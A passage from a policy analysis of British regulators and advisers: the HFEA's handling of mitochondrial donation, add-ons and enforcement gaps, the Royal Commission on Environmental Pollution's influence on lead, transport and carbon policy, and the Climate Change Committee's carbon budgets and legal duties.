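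The rule on permitted embryos would have made this technique a crime. But when Parliament amended the Act in 2008, it let ministers make an exception by regulation for a process "designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". Such regulations need a vote in both Houses but do not reopen the rest of the Act, so Parliament could consider the technique later without a new argument about abortion or the status of the embryo.

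The science was not ready in 2008. The HFEA convened a panel of experts at ministers' request, and the panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but asked for more experiments. In 2012 the HFEA ran a public consultation with workshops, a survey and open meetings, and in March 2013 it told ministers it had found broad support for allowing the treatment under strict controls. The Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The Lords followed three weeks later by 280 to 48, and the regulations took effect on 29 October.

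The regulations (copy held by BioDiritto, an Italian law archive) permit two techniques, pronuclear transfer and a similar one that uses unfertilised eggs. Before either can be used, the HFEA must determine, for each named woman, that a child who inherits the fault would be at significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease. Parliament also decided that the donor is not a legal parent, and that the child can learn some facts about her at 16 but not her name.

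The vote did not oblige the HFEA to license anyone. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific report, which recommended cautious use in late 2016, and accepted that advice in December. In March 2017 it licensed the Newcastle Fertility Centre, whose treatments led to all the British births published so far. It added the new guidance to its Code of Practice the following month. An HFEA committee then considered patients one at a time and had approved 35 by July 2025.

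That month Louise Hyslop and colleagues at Newcastle reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women who had begun the procedure, seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and another was pregnant. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level at which disease normally appears. The babies were developing normally. The results are encouraging, but eight children are too few to reveal a rare harm, and the oldest were still very young. Doctors will need to follow them for years, partly because a small amount of faulty DNA carried over from the mother might increase with age.

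In this case, Parliament decided whether to allow a new kind of inheritance, for what purpose and by which methods. It left the HFEA to judge when the evidence was good enough, which clinic was competent and which women qualified. This division spared MPs from assessing laboratory results and the HFEA from deciding on its own authority whether the treatment was acceptable in principle. By voting first, Parliament also gave the HFEA a clear mandate to proceed slowly.

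The drawbacks were delay and, for a time, secrecy. Ten years passed between the votes and the published results. In 2023 the HFEA confirmed only that there had been fewer than five births, in reply to a newspaper's freedom of information request. It had a good reason to protect the families' privacy, but outsiders had little evidence for judging the programme. An American doctor's team took a faster, less regulated route, carrying out a related procedure in Mexico, where no law prohibited it, and a baby was born in 2016. That birth gave scientists one case, without the systematic follow-up that the British clinic offers its patients.

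### Treatments that the HFEA can rate but not stop

A clinic that wants to sell an "add-on" faces far fewer obstacles. Add-ons are optional extras that supposedly improve the chance of a baby, such as scratching the lining of the womb before treatment or giving drugs to suppress the immune system. The evidence for many of them is weak. Patients often pay for them on top of the cycle itself, since the NHS funded only 24% of IVF cycles in England in 2021, compared with 58% in Scotland.

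The HFEA publishes evidence-based ratings of common add-ons and tells clinics to discuss the benefits and risks with each patient, but it can do no more. The 2023 review found that some clinics still routinely offered add-ons rated red, the worst rating. It also recommended a voluntary scheme to collect data on how many patients receive add-ons. The HFEA records every licensed treatment, but it could not readily tell whether its ratings changed what clinics sold.

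Persuasion has worked elsewhere, in reducing multiple births. These are the biggest health risk of IVF and usually result from transferring more than one embryo. The HFEA revised its Code and worked with doctors' professional bodies to promote single transfers. Multiple births fell as a result, even though clinics had challenged the compulsory cap in court, and the review called the fall a notable success. A few clinics kept high rates, however, and in 2023 the HFEA said it had no power to tackle them directly.

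Incentives probably explain the difference between the two cases. Doctors could see that transferring a second embryo added little to the chance of a birth and endangered the mother and babies, and they had little to lose by stopping. Add-ons, by contrast, bring in money, often cause no obvious injury and appeal to patients who want to feel they have tried everything. Guidance works best when the profession already agrees with it and nobody earns much by ignoring it.

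The HFEA has even less influence over the online firms that leave only the licensed steps to a clinic. Some of these firms list an "HFEA regulatory fee" among their prices, and some publish their own success rates. Patients have told the HFEA that they assumed it regulated the whole service. A written agreement between the firm and the clinic sometimes covers the quality of the work, but often there is none. The HFEA wants the law to cover all fertility services sold in Britain, whether online or in a building. It accepts that no regulator could effectively police private sperm donation between people who meet online.

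### Few sanctions between advice and closure

When a licensed clinic breaks the rules, the HFEA can write to it, meet its managers and make recommendations. If these fail, its formal options are to change, suspend or revoke the licence. It cannot fine a clinic, whereas the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes in England, can fine a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm and can also issue warning notices.

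The HFEA also objects that it must show that it has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke a licence before it can take the milder steps of suspending the licence or attaching a condition. A bad clinic may therefore stay open without restrictions for longer than it should. Closing a clinic is rarely good for its patients either, so the HFEA hesitates to use revocation, its strongest power.

The wording of the Act only partly supports this account. The regulator can suspend a licence only if it suspects there are grounds to revoke it. But section 18A separately allows it to add a condition to a licence, and does not mention revocation. The grounds for revocation are also broad. One is that the person responsible has failed in their duty to see that the clinic complies with its conditions, so on a plain reading even one serious breach could be enough. The delay while a clinic appeals looks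 like a bigger obstacle to imposing conditions than the legal test.

The HFEA acknowledged in a 2022 discussion paper that, unlike some other regulators, it had not tried "naming and shaming" clinics or announcing when it was considering action against them. Publicity might work well in a market where patients choose and pay for their clinic. It could also ruin a clinic that turned out to have done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to use it cautiously but not to rule it out.

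Fines would still fill a gap, because they would hurt the owners without interrupting anyone's treatment, and the HFEA could match the amount to the offence. Some respondents to its consultation worried that rich clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business or pass them on to patients. The HFEA replied that fines have improved compliance in other sectors. Both sides may be right, since a fine works only if it is larger than the profit from breaking the rule. The fine for selling an expensive add-on to thousands of patients would have to be very large.

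### Embryo models made from stem cells

A stem-cell-based embryo model is a cluster of cells, grown without egg or sperm, that imitates part or all of an early embryo. In 2023 researchers reported models that resembled human embryos about two weeks old, close to the age at which the law requires laboratories to destroy real ones. Models could help scientists study early pregnancy using fewer embryos. They also raise the question of how closely a model must resemble an embryo before it should get the same protection.

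The Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which does little to settle whether an embryo model counts as one. The HFEA treats the models as outside its remit, so researchers need no licence to work on them and the 14-day limit does not apply. The most alarming use would be placing a model in a woman. The Act forbids placing any embryo other than a permitted embryo in a woman, but this ban may not cover a model if a model is not an embryo.

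A similar problem arose with cloning. The original Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos were therefore outside the Act, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law to stop anyone from putting one in a womb. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, holding that Parliament had meant to cover all live human embryos, however they were created. A court might take the same view of an embryo model that could develop into a baby. It would be less likely to do so for today's models, and researchers cannot plan their work around a ruling that no court has yet made.

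Parliament foresaw in 2008 that the definition of "embryo" might become outdated, even if it did not foresee these models in particular. Since 2009, section 1 of the Act has let ministers extend the definition by regulation to things it would otherwise miss, if developments in science or medicine make this desirable. The power excludes anything that contains animal DNA.

An embryo model reclassified as an embryo would fall under the rules for embryos, including the 14-day limit, which the HFEA thinks would be disproportionate. In 2023 it welcomed a plan for voluntary guidelines and said that some lighter form of statutory regulation might follow. Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, published a voluntary code in July 2024. Researchers who follow it agree not to place a model in the womb of a woman or an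 animal, and to justify how long they grow each one. Like the Voluntary Licensing Authority of the 1980s, the code can guide scientists who care about their reputation and funding but cannot compel anyone else.

### The 2023 proposals and the government's response

The HFEA consulted the public in early 2023 and published 15 proposals that November. The most important for enforcement would give it the power to impose fines and a wider choice of sanctions. It also asked for a general duty to protect patients, because the Act protects the embryo and the welfare of the future child but does not explicitly cover patients' safety. Other proposals would let it inspect good clinics less often, allow deputies for the person responsible and speed up appeals.

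Some of the changes would affect families more than clinics. Because cheap DNA tests already make anonymity hard to guarantee, parents could learn a donor's identity from the child's birth. At present the child must wait until 18. Clinics would share records with the NHS unless a patient opted out, which would deal with the missing reports of hyperstimulation. Patients could also donate embryos to a research bank. At present they must choose a specific project, and many clinics have no links to one.

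The last two proposals concern new science. The HFEA would like to approve some unproven treatments for a trial period at a few clinics, and would like Parliament to make more use of regulations like those on mitochondrial donation. This would move some decisions from the Act to the regulator. The HFEA recognised that people might accuse it of "writing its own rules", and suggested regular reports to a parliamentary committee as a safeguard.

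In a report published the same month, the independent reviewers agreed that most of the proposals would improve regulation. They thought the HFEA was well run and its executive team capable. They had fairly little evidence about patients' experience. They visited one clinic and heard from 18 people with patient, professional or business interests in fertility treatment, and they held no public consultation because the HFEA was already running one. But they also interviewed other regulators, who had seen how fines and risk-based inspection worked in practice.

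The review concluded that ministers could make some of the changes without a new Act. An order under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, which lets ministers remove unnecessary burdens from existing laws, could change the inspection rules and the management of clinics. Introducing all the new enforcement powers would need primary legislation, which has to compete with other bills for time in Parliament.

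The main gaps remained in late 2026. In June the HFEA was still asking peers for wider powers. The July framework agreement with the Department of Health and Social Care could not grant them, because such an agreement covers only relations between a ministry and its regulator. The HFEA, which first made concrete proposals in public in 2020, said successive ministers had accepted that the law needed to change. For mitochondrial donation, ministers had been able to use a power that Parliament had put into the Act seven years earlier, but they had no similar power to let the HFEA fine a clinic.

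## How the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution influenced policy without legal powers

Unlike the HFEA, which can close a clinic that breaks the rules, the RCEP could not compel anyone to act, and no law obliged ministers to answer its reports. Over four decades, it still recommended several measures that governments later adopted, including unleaded petrol and a target for cutting carbon emissions by 2050. Governments ignored some of its other reports, and sometimes moved in the direction it wanted for their own reasons. Seven reports from 1976 to 2002 illustrate most of these outcomes.

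### How the commission made a report

The commission first met early in 1970 under the botanist Sir Eric Ashby. Its warrant asked it to advise on pollution "both national and international", on whether there was enough research into it, and on future dangers. As Lawton and colleagues explain, members took "pollution" to cover anything that harmed or threatened human health or the environment. Members normally chose their own subjects. By 2006 ministers had chosen only three, most recently a study of people living beside fields sprayed with pesticides.

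Members consulted widely before choosing subjects. In 1981 they asked a range of organisations which kinds of pollution seemed most threatening, and the replies persuaded them to report on lead first. In 2005 they invited suggestions for their 27th report. The Royal Society (2005), Britain's national academy of science, recommended a study of how governments implement environmental policies, but the commission chose new industrial materials, including nanoparticles, instead. In 1994 a columnist in The Independent criticised this freedom, complaining of the "unfettered licence" of a body that had made itself permanent.

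The commission's members worked part time, with a small secretariat. They read the published research, held seminars, visited sites and took written and oral evidence, some of it from the public. Major studies were slow. The commission announced its energy study in August 1997 and published the report in June 2000. Officials could correct mistakes in drafts. According to Hansard (1994), the environment department saw early drafts of parts of that year's transport report "for factual comment", but the environment secretary received a copy only the day before publication, which left him almost no time to bargain over the conclusions.

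The commission submitted each report to the Queen, and the government presented it to Parliament. Ministers normally published a detailed reply within a year, and either House might then hold a debate. Replying was only a custom, but of the 28 reports the commission had produced by 2006, Lawton and colleagues list just two that governments had failed to answer. Ministers were less careful about timing, and took 32 months to reply to the energy report.

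| Year | Subject | Main recommendation | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Nuclear power | No major expansion until there was a safe way to deal with the most radioactive waste | Approved more reactors without a permanent disposal site |
| 1976 | Industrial pollution | A single system of control for air, water and land | Thought it too radical, then legislated in 1990 |
| 1983 | Lead | Remove lead from petrol | Accepted the same day; leaded petrol stayed on sale until 2000 |
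| 1989 | Genetically engineered organisms | Legal controls on their release | Legislated in 1990 |
| 1994 | Transport | Much dearer fuel, and money moved from roads to public transport | Gave no formal reply; a later government adopted similar policies in part |
| 2000 | Energy | Cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by about 2050 | Accepted the target in 2003 but refused a carbon tax |
| 2002 | Aviation | Tax flights and restrain the growth of air travel | Gave no formal reply by 2006 |

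### Lead in petrol

Oil companies used to add lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. In 1981 Tom King, an environment minister, announced that they would have to reduce the lead content from 0.40 to 0.15 grams per litre by the end of 1985. Labour wanted to remove lead altogether. King replied that Labour's approach would take 25 years to cut pollution as much as his would.

The commission published its report on 18 April 1983. Hansard (1983) records King, by then the environment secretary, summarising it for the Commons. The average person's blood contained about a quarter of the concentration of lead at which symptoms of poisoning sometimes appear. The commission knew of no other toxin that was so widespread at even a tenth of its harmful level. It accepted that scientists were still uncertain whether ordinary exposure did any damage, and based its case on the narrow margin of safety.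 It wanted all new cars to run on unleaded petrol from an early date. A European directive forbade member states to set a lead limit below 0.15 grams per litre, so the commission also asked ministers to start negotiating a change.

King accepted the advice on petrol that day. A newspaper article, *Britain bans petrol lead to protect children, but N.Z. not following suit*, puts the announcement within an hour of the Commission's report being published. That was too little time to consider the report and reverse a policy, so ministers must have decided beforehand. But they had not said so in public. Five weeks earlier, when an MP asked about phasing lead out, the transport minister Lynda Chalker still replied with the planned cut to 0.15 grams.

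Chalker also mentioned the letters she was getting from supporters of CLEAR, the Campaign for Lead-free Air. Since 1982 CLEAR had brought together political parties, trade unions, schools and environmental health officers, and polls found that 90% of the public supported it. The Independent's *Change at the pumps*, a set of short profiles of the campaigners, credits them with the government's decision and does not mention the commission. Labour had also promised to eliminate lead, and a general election followed in June. German carmakers had just asked their government for lead-free petrol, and manufacturers that exported to the United States already built cars to run on it. King told MPs that attitudes had "changed markedly even within the past two years", partly because refineries no longer expected to need so much new investment.

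So Britain would probably have given up leaded petrol without the commission, though perhaps later. An official review in 1980 had been unable to decide whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence, and ministers had relied on that uncertainty. The commission gave them an argument from safety margins, which allowed them to act without first resolving it. The commission had also endorsed the 1981 reduction as an intermediate stage, so King could describe the new policy as the next step, while his Labour opponent, Gerald Kaufman, called it a U-turn. Eldon Griffiths, a Conservative who had once chaired the department's clean air council, congratulated King on overcoming the oil and car industries, something Griffiths had failed to do himself.

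Leaded petrol remained on sale until 2000, long after the government had accepted the commission's recommendation on petrol. Drivers had little incentive to switch until 1987, when the government began taxing unleaded petrol at a lower rate. The commission had also made recommendations on paint, water pipes and other sources of lead, and in July 1983 ministers were still promising to respond to those.

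### The two reports of 1976

In its sixth report the commission, then under the physicist Sir Brian Flowers, said that Britain should not greatly expand nuclear power until someone had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" how to deal safely with high-level radioactive waste. Lawton and colleagues recall that the recommendation surprised the establishment. Ministers still approved the Sizewell B reactor in 1987, although Britain had no permanent site for the waste.

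Cost explains better than the commission's influence why Britain built far fewer reactors after 1976 than its governments had planned. In 1989 the government stopped plans for further reactors when preparations to sell off the electricity industry showed how expensive they were. In 2000 the commission was still repeating its condition, insisting in the press release for its energy report, *Royal Commission calls for transformation in the UK's use of energy* (2000), that both scientists and the public must be satisfied about waste before anyone built a new nuclear power station. A permanent body can maintain an objection for a quarter of a century, but there is little sign that ministers felt bound by this one.

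The fifth report, on industrial pollution, had more effect. In 1976 separate authorities dealt with air, water and waste. A factory could satisfy the air inspectors by washing its chimney gases, and then pour the dirty water into a river. The commission wanted one inspectorate to look at everything a factory released and find the option that did least damage overall. Parliament introduced such a system in the Environmental Protection Act 1990, and European law later required something similar in every member state. By 2003 British regulators had to consider all the significant pollutants from a large industrial site before granting it a permit.

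Other influences could also have contributed over those fourteen years. According to O'Hare's summary of his talk at the 2016 seminar on the commission, the political scientist Albert Weale sees a general change in British environmental policy, away from pragmatic case-by-case control, and attributes part of it to ideas from continental Europe. Still, the commission's proposal was specific, the government opposed it at the time, and the eventual law followed it closely. Few of the commission's other reports offer such good evidence of delayed influence.

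The commission did not always succeed when it made the same kind of argument again. In 2002 its 23rd report argued for a similarly joined-up approach to land-use planning, but met with little interest. Susan Owens, the commission's historian, discusses the two reports together, and Fisher quotes her remark that "integrated spatial strategies did not make for compelling headlines". The commission's good record was evidently not enough to get attention for a dull subject.

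### Genetically engineered organisms

The commission reported on genetically engineered organisms in 1989, when companies and laboratories were beginning to develop crops and microbes for outdoor use and the rules for releasing them were rudimentary. Lawton and colleagues call the report influential and use it as the model for the commission's later study of nanoparticles, another technology with large promised benefits and poorly understood risks. The 1990 Act that reformed industrial pollution control also created a system of consents for releasing modified organisms.

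Britain would have had to legislate even without the commission, because the European Community adopted its own directive on such releases in April 1990. The commission is therefore more likely to have affected the content of the British rules than the decision to introduce them. It also had the advantage of advising early. No department had a long-standing policy to defend, as the transport department did in 1994, and few firms had yet sold a product that the rules might take off the market.

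### Transport

In 1989 the government forecast a large increase in traffic and planned a much bigger road-building programme to make room for it. Critics called this "predict and provide". The commission rejected the approach in its 18th report, published in October 1994. The Independent reported that members wanted the government to double the real price of fuel by 2005, beginning with a rise of 19p a gallon in the next Budget. They also wanted it to move large sums from roads to public transport.

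Ministers disagreed about how to respond to the report. John Gummer, the environment secretary, objected to an official statement about it, and the prime minister's office had the wording changed, according to The Independent. Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, then called the report "an important contribution". Within about a week, Labour had tabled a Commons motion against the government that quoted the commission's criticism. In February 1995 ministers were "currently considering the terms" of their reply, according to Hansard (1995). An MP asked about the reply again in January 1996, but the government never issued a formal one.

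In 2002 the commission paid the Institute for European Environmental Policy, a research organisation, to assess its work on transport. The resulting *Review of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's 20th Report on Transport* (Fergusson, Skinner and Keles, 2002) concedes that the commission's 1994 report did not obviously change government policy, which by some criteria makes it a failure, but argues that it was among the commission's most influential. The new Labour government formally replied to a follow-up report from 1997, and the commission found many of its recommendations reflected in the government's Transport White Paper, though it was disappointed by how slowly ministers put them into practice.

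The case for influence is weaker here than for industrial pollution, because policy had begun to change before the commission reported. As Fergusson and colleagues point out, a committee of MPs had said in 1990 that transport policy was out of step with environmental concerns. The government introduced automatic above-inflation increases in fuel duty in 1993, and in March 1994 it told local planners to reduce the need to travel. In its evidence to the commission, the government accepted that road users should pay for the environmental damage they cause, as Estates Gazette's *Transport and the environment* reported. The commission and the Labour opposition may both have been responding to the same change in opinion. Even so, the report gave critics of road-building a detailed, quantified case from a respected source, and Labour used it at once.

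### The 60% carbon target

People remember the commission's June 2000 energy report for one of its 87 recommendations, that Britain should plan to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions by about 60% by 2050.

The commission took 550 parts per million, about double the level before industrialisation, as the highest concentration of carbon dioxide that the world should allow. It then assumed that countries would eventually share the permitted emissions equally per person. Under this scheme, known as contraction and convergence, total emissions shrink while rich and poor countries move towards the same amount per head, which the commission expected them to reach in 2050. Because the average Briton emitted far more than that amount, the commission concluded that Britain would have to cut its emissions by about 60%.

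Ministers published the UK Government's formal reply on 24 February 2003, the same day as an energy White Paper. They agreed to put Britain on a path to the 60% cut but did not accept the reasoning that led to it. They said contraction and convergence was one of several possible models for a global agreement, and it was too early to choose. They also refused to replace an existing levy on business energy with a carbon tax that would cover households, because they worried about people who could not afford to heat their homes.

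This is the clearest case of direct influence among the seven. Fergusson and colleagues note that governments seldom credit outsiders for a policy, but in October 2003 a minister told the Commons that the White Paper had accepted the commission's recommendation. The number is distinctive, and officials who had reviewed energy policy for the prime minister a year earlier had thought it premature to adopt. But the circumstances were favourable. Britain was already on course to meet its commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and wanted to lead the next round of negotiations. Most of its nuclear stations were due to close by 2025, so ministers needed a long-term energy plan. A target for 2050 also required very little of the politicians who announced it, whereas a carbon tax would have raised household bills within their term of office.

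### Aviation

The commission published its special report on aircraft on 29 November 2002, while the government was consulting the public about airport expansion. Sir Tom Blundell, who had also chaired the energy study, warned that aircraft emissions would become a major contributor to global warming if traffic kept growing. edie's *Air traffic growth will trigger climate change* reports that the commission wanted travellers to use trains for many short journeys and opposed the government's plans for airports. Hansard (2002) records a peer asking about the commission's call for a tax of £40 to £100 on every air ticket. The minister answered that the government would "note with interest" what the commission had said.

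In June 2004 another peer asked when a response would come. A minister replied that the transport secretary had met Blundell to discuss the report in March 2003, but that it was "one of over 500,000 responses to the consultation" (Hansard, 2004). By treating the report as a consultation response, ministers avoided having to answer it point by point. Their White Paper of December 2003 had supported new runways.

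The energy and aviation reports are worth comparing because the same chairman presented both, only two and a half years apart, and both relied on the same concern about the climate. The Sustainable Development Commission, a separate body that audited the government's record, joined the Royal Commission at a press conference on aviation. Lawton and colleagues think that the transport and aviation reports went unanswered because they concerned people's lifestyles, which governments of any party find harder to tackle than pollution from factories. This is plausible, since drivers who switched to unleaded petrol could go on driving as before, while a passenger who had to pay £100 more for a ticket might not fly. But the explanation comes from members of the commission, and they place none of the blame on their own advice. The aviation report also asked for a large, immediate tax, which was a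 much bolder request than the energy report's target half a century away, and members could have expected it to be less welcome.

### Owens's account of influence

Owens, a Cambridge geographer, published the main history of the commission in 2015. She rejects the idea that experts supply facts and governments then act on them. In her account, as Fisher describes it, some reports were "direct hits" that governments adopted quickly, while others worked by "slowly changing the frame", altering over the years how officials and politicians understood a problem. Much of the commission's success came when its recommendations suited "the political temper of the times".

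According to the abstract of an earlier article by Owens, reproduced in the blog post *Experts and environmental law* (2013), the commission's mix of specialists, independence, contacts and long life made its influence possible. Owens thinks that the commission, though independent, could not be "aloof" because it needed officials to trust it and talk to it. The drafts that officials checked in 1994 are a small example of this contact. The commission's long life also let it return to transport after three years with a second report, which a temporary committee could not have done.

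Lead and the 60% target count as direct hits, and industrial pollution is a good example of a slow change in the frame. But the account can fit any result. If ministers act at once, the report was a direct hit. If they act in fifteen years, it changed the frame, and if they never act, the political mood was wrong. The account therefore explains a result only if there is evidence of the mood other than the government's decision. For lead, that evidence is the opinion polls, the election promises and the behaviour of foreign carmakers. For aviation, it is the airport consultation already under way when the commission reported. A claim of slow influence likewise needs an idea specific enough to recognise in later policy. The industrial pollution proposal meets that standard and the transport report meets it in part, but the condition on nuclear waste does not, because nobody in government applied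 it.

Owens was a member of the commission from 1998 to 2008, so she had a stake in its reputation. Five of the seven reports appeared before she joined. The other two, on energy and aviation, appeared while she was a member, and ministers accepted the main recommendation of one and ignored the other. Official documents confirm both outcomes. She also describes the disappointing reception of the 2002 planning report, also from her time there, which one would not expect in a history written to flatter the commission. Membership probably helped her in some ways, since an outsider could not have watched the members argue.

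Owens's position is a bigger problem for claims about what persuaded ministers. Fergusson and colleagues warn that policy decisions usually leave no "audit trail", so neither she nor her critics can check most of these claims against a record.

Two reviews from outside the commission were favourable. Consultants from within the sponsor department judged it the most cost-effective way of getting such advice and reached a "very positive" overall conclusion (Hansard, 2000). In 2007, independent consultants examined the quality and impact of its studies and found a continuing need for its work (Defra, *Report on Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution published*, 2007). The following year the department called its reports "highly influential" and gave it a budget of about £1 million (*Response to the review of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, 2008). These judgements support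 Owens's view that the commission mattered, but they carry less weight because the department paid for both the reviews and the commission, and because a new government decided within three years to do without it.

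## The Climate Change Committee and the legal duty to answer advice

Ministers broke custom, but not the law, when they gave no formal reply to the RCEP's transport and aviation reports. The Climate Change Act 2008 gave a later adviser, the Climate Change Committee (called the Committee on Climate Change in the Act), a stronger position, between that of a purely advisory body and a licensing body. The committee cannot forbid anyone to burn coal or fly, and ministers may reject everything it recommends. But they must ask for its advice before they set a limit on national emissions, publish their reasons if they set a different limit from the one it recommends, and answer its annual report by a fixed date.

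### How a carbon budget becomes law

A carbon budget is a legal limit on Britain's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. The budgets lead towards a target for 2050, originally an 80% cut from the 1990 level and, since 2019, net zero. Under section 3 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers must "obtain, and take into account" the committee's advice before proposing to change that target.

Ministers have to set each budget about twelve years before it begins. The seventh, for 2038 to 2042, took sixteen months to go through the whole procedure. In February 2025 the Climate Change Committee recommended a limit equivalent to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 87% below the 1990 level. The Environmental Audit Committee, made up of MPs, held an inquiry and endorsed the figure. On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), put a draft order before Parliament with the same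 limit and an assessment of the likely effects of higher and lower limits.

Both Houses must approve such an order and cannot amend it. The Commons approved the order on 24 June by 332 votes to 94, according to Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*, an online voting record. The sixth budget had passed in 2021 without a full Commons debate because ministers sent it to a small committee of MPs. The Environmental Audit Committee asked ministers not to do that again, and they agreed, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers.

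On the same day, MPs voted to count Britain's share of emissions from international aviation and shipping, starting with the sixth carbon budget, which begins in 2033.

MPs vote on a carbon budget before the government publishes its plan for meeting it. They approved the seventh budget without having seen the full set of policies that would achieve it. Miliband promised that plan "as soon as is reasonably practicable".

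### The annual report and the government's reply

Part 2 of the Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, requires the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament, by 15 October, a response to "the points raised" in the committee's annual progress report. The 2026 report came out on the day of the carbon budget vote. According to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026), the committee found that emissions had fallen by 1.8% in 2025 and that Britain was on track for its fourth and fifth budgets but was switching to electricity too slowly. Transport and buildings were a growing part of the problem. In September the Environmental Audit Committee called in Emma Pinchbeck, the Climate Change Committee's chief executive, to discuss the findings.

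Ministers can extend the deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects. In 2019 they published their replies on the usual deadline, 15 October (Hansard, 2019). But the UK government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) is dated 30 March 2023, five and a half months after the usual deadline. The government answered the next report eleven days after the usual date. Even the longer of these delays was far shorter than the RCEP's wait for a reply on energy.

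The Act sets no penalty for a late or evasive reply, but it makes evasion easier to spot. In 2025 the UK government set out its answers in a table, organised by department, so readers could look up each ministry's response to each recommendation.

### Influence on parliamentary debate

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, and its influence on debate grew over the decade, extending beyond carbon budgets to subjects such as energy policy and spending on flood defences. The researchers asked whether the committee was a "knowledge broker" that supplied trusted information or merely gave ministers cover for decisions they had already taken. They found that it was mostly a knowledge broker.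 Politicians used its work to hold the government to account and to argue for more ambitious policy.

A mention in a debate shows that a speaker found the committee useful, but not that it changed a decision. Interviews can reveal more about what happened in private, and the same three researchers also interviewed people involved in climate policy. Their 2018 report attributed the committee's success to "rigorous analysis and extensive stakeholder engagement", according to Research Professional News' *Climate change advice under threat, report finds* (2018). But people who have worked with an adviser may overrate it, and Fankhauser had been a member of the committee until 2016. The count of debates is less vulnerable to this bias because anyone can repeat the search. However, it stops in 2018, when the main parties still broadly agreed about climate policy.

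A comparison with Denmark modestly supports the idea that the legal framework matters. Danish parties commit themselves to climate policy through agreements with one another, and researchers thought the country's advisory council had little influence, according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*. Parties that have already reached an agreement may also have less use for an adviser.

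### Targets accepted, policies refused

Ministers adopted the committee's recommended level for every carbon budget before the seventh, according to *Seventh Carbon Budget sets clear framework for binding limits on UK emissions*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld. They did so again for the seventh in 2026.

Its advice on how to meet the budgets has done much worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, found 700 recommendations in the annual progress reports from 2009 to 2020. The government had responded to only 592 of them, despite its legal duty to respond. The researchers classed each response as an acceptance, a rejection or a non-committal reply. *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from CAST, a university research centre on climate and society, gives the rates of rejection and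 non-committal replies, from which the acceptance rate can be calculated.

| Subject of the advice | Recommendations answered | Accepted | Non-committal reply | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 484 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| Adapting to climate change | 108 | 27% | 24% | 49% |

Overall the government accepted 23%, and it accepted only 2% of those in full, which would be about three recommendations in twelve years.

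Written acceptance is an imperfect measure, as Dudley and colleagues acknowledge. Ministers can accept a recommendation and do nothing, or reject it and adopt it later under another name. On adaptation, ministers were nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation as a new one, which is some sign of delayed success.

The study also found that advice on cutting emissions was over four times as likely to be accepted if it covered several sectors of the economy instead of one. It was less likely to be accepted if it concerned buildings or included a number or a date. CAST concludes that advisers should make short, clear recommendations to a single department. That would make ministers easier to hold to account, but it would not obviously get more recommendations accepted. Broad recommendations without numbers may be accepted more often because they commit the government to little.

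Ministers probably follow advice on budgets more readily than advice on policies for two reasons. A minister who departs from the recommended budget must publish reasons and defend them before a vote, whereas one who rejects a policy need only write a paragraph in the annual reply. A limit for 2040 also mostly binds later politicians, while a rule about boilers affects voters now. This difference in timing must explain at least part of the gap, because ministers treated the RCEP's carbon target and its carbon tax just as differently when they had no duty to explain their decisions.

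The budget of October 2026 fits this pattern. Four months after the Commons approved the new carbon budget, the chancellor, John Healey, dropped no climate target and told MPs that the government remained "unshakably committed to net-zero". But he also made cheaper energy the first priority, and cut £1 billion from a programme to make homes warmer and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture projects, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026).

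### What the courts have added

Campaigners have taken ministers to court over their plans for meeting the budgets, and in July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy did not comply with the Act. Mr Justice Holgate found that the minister had approved the strategy without being told how much each policy would contribute, and that the published version had not given Parliament enough information to judge it. The policies that officials could quantify added up to only about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. Ministers had to produce a new plan by the end of March 2023, which may explain why their reply to the committee was so late that year.

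In May 2024 the court ruled against the replacement too. Mr Justice Sheldon held that the minister had wrongly assumed every policy would deliver all its expected savings. Miliband published another plan in October 2025. When a peer asked in March 2026 whether it would meet the sixth budget, the energy minister Lord Whitehead mentioned the "several legal challenges" and said Miliband had made "a full and rigorous assessment" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

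Both judges enforced the duty to have a properly evidenced plan for meeting a budget that Parliament had approved. Neither ordered ministers to adopt a policy that the committee had recommended. The rulings still help the committee indirectly. Its advice has no legal force of its own, but ministers have always set the budget in law at the level it recommended, and campaigners can then sue over the plan to meet that budget.

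### Whether the committee narrows political choice

Critics can object that this gives an unelected committee too much power. The committee proposes an emissions limit, ministers adopt it, and MPs can only approve or reject it. A government elected years later on different promises may then be taken to court over a limit it had no part in choosing.

George Smeeton gives the usual reply in *Analysis*, a commentary for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, which argues for climate action. Ministers can set a budget above or below the committee's figure, and it becomes law only if both Houses approve it. The government also had more than a year to consider the advice on the seventh budget.

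This is correct in law but less convincing as a description of practice. No government has used its freedom to set a different level, and most MPs had no chance to debate the sixth budget. The full debate in 2026 was an improvement, though MPs still had to vote before seeing the delivery plan.
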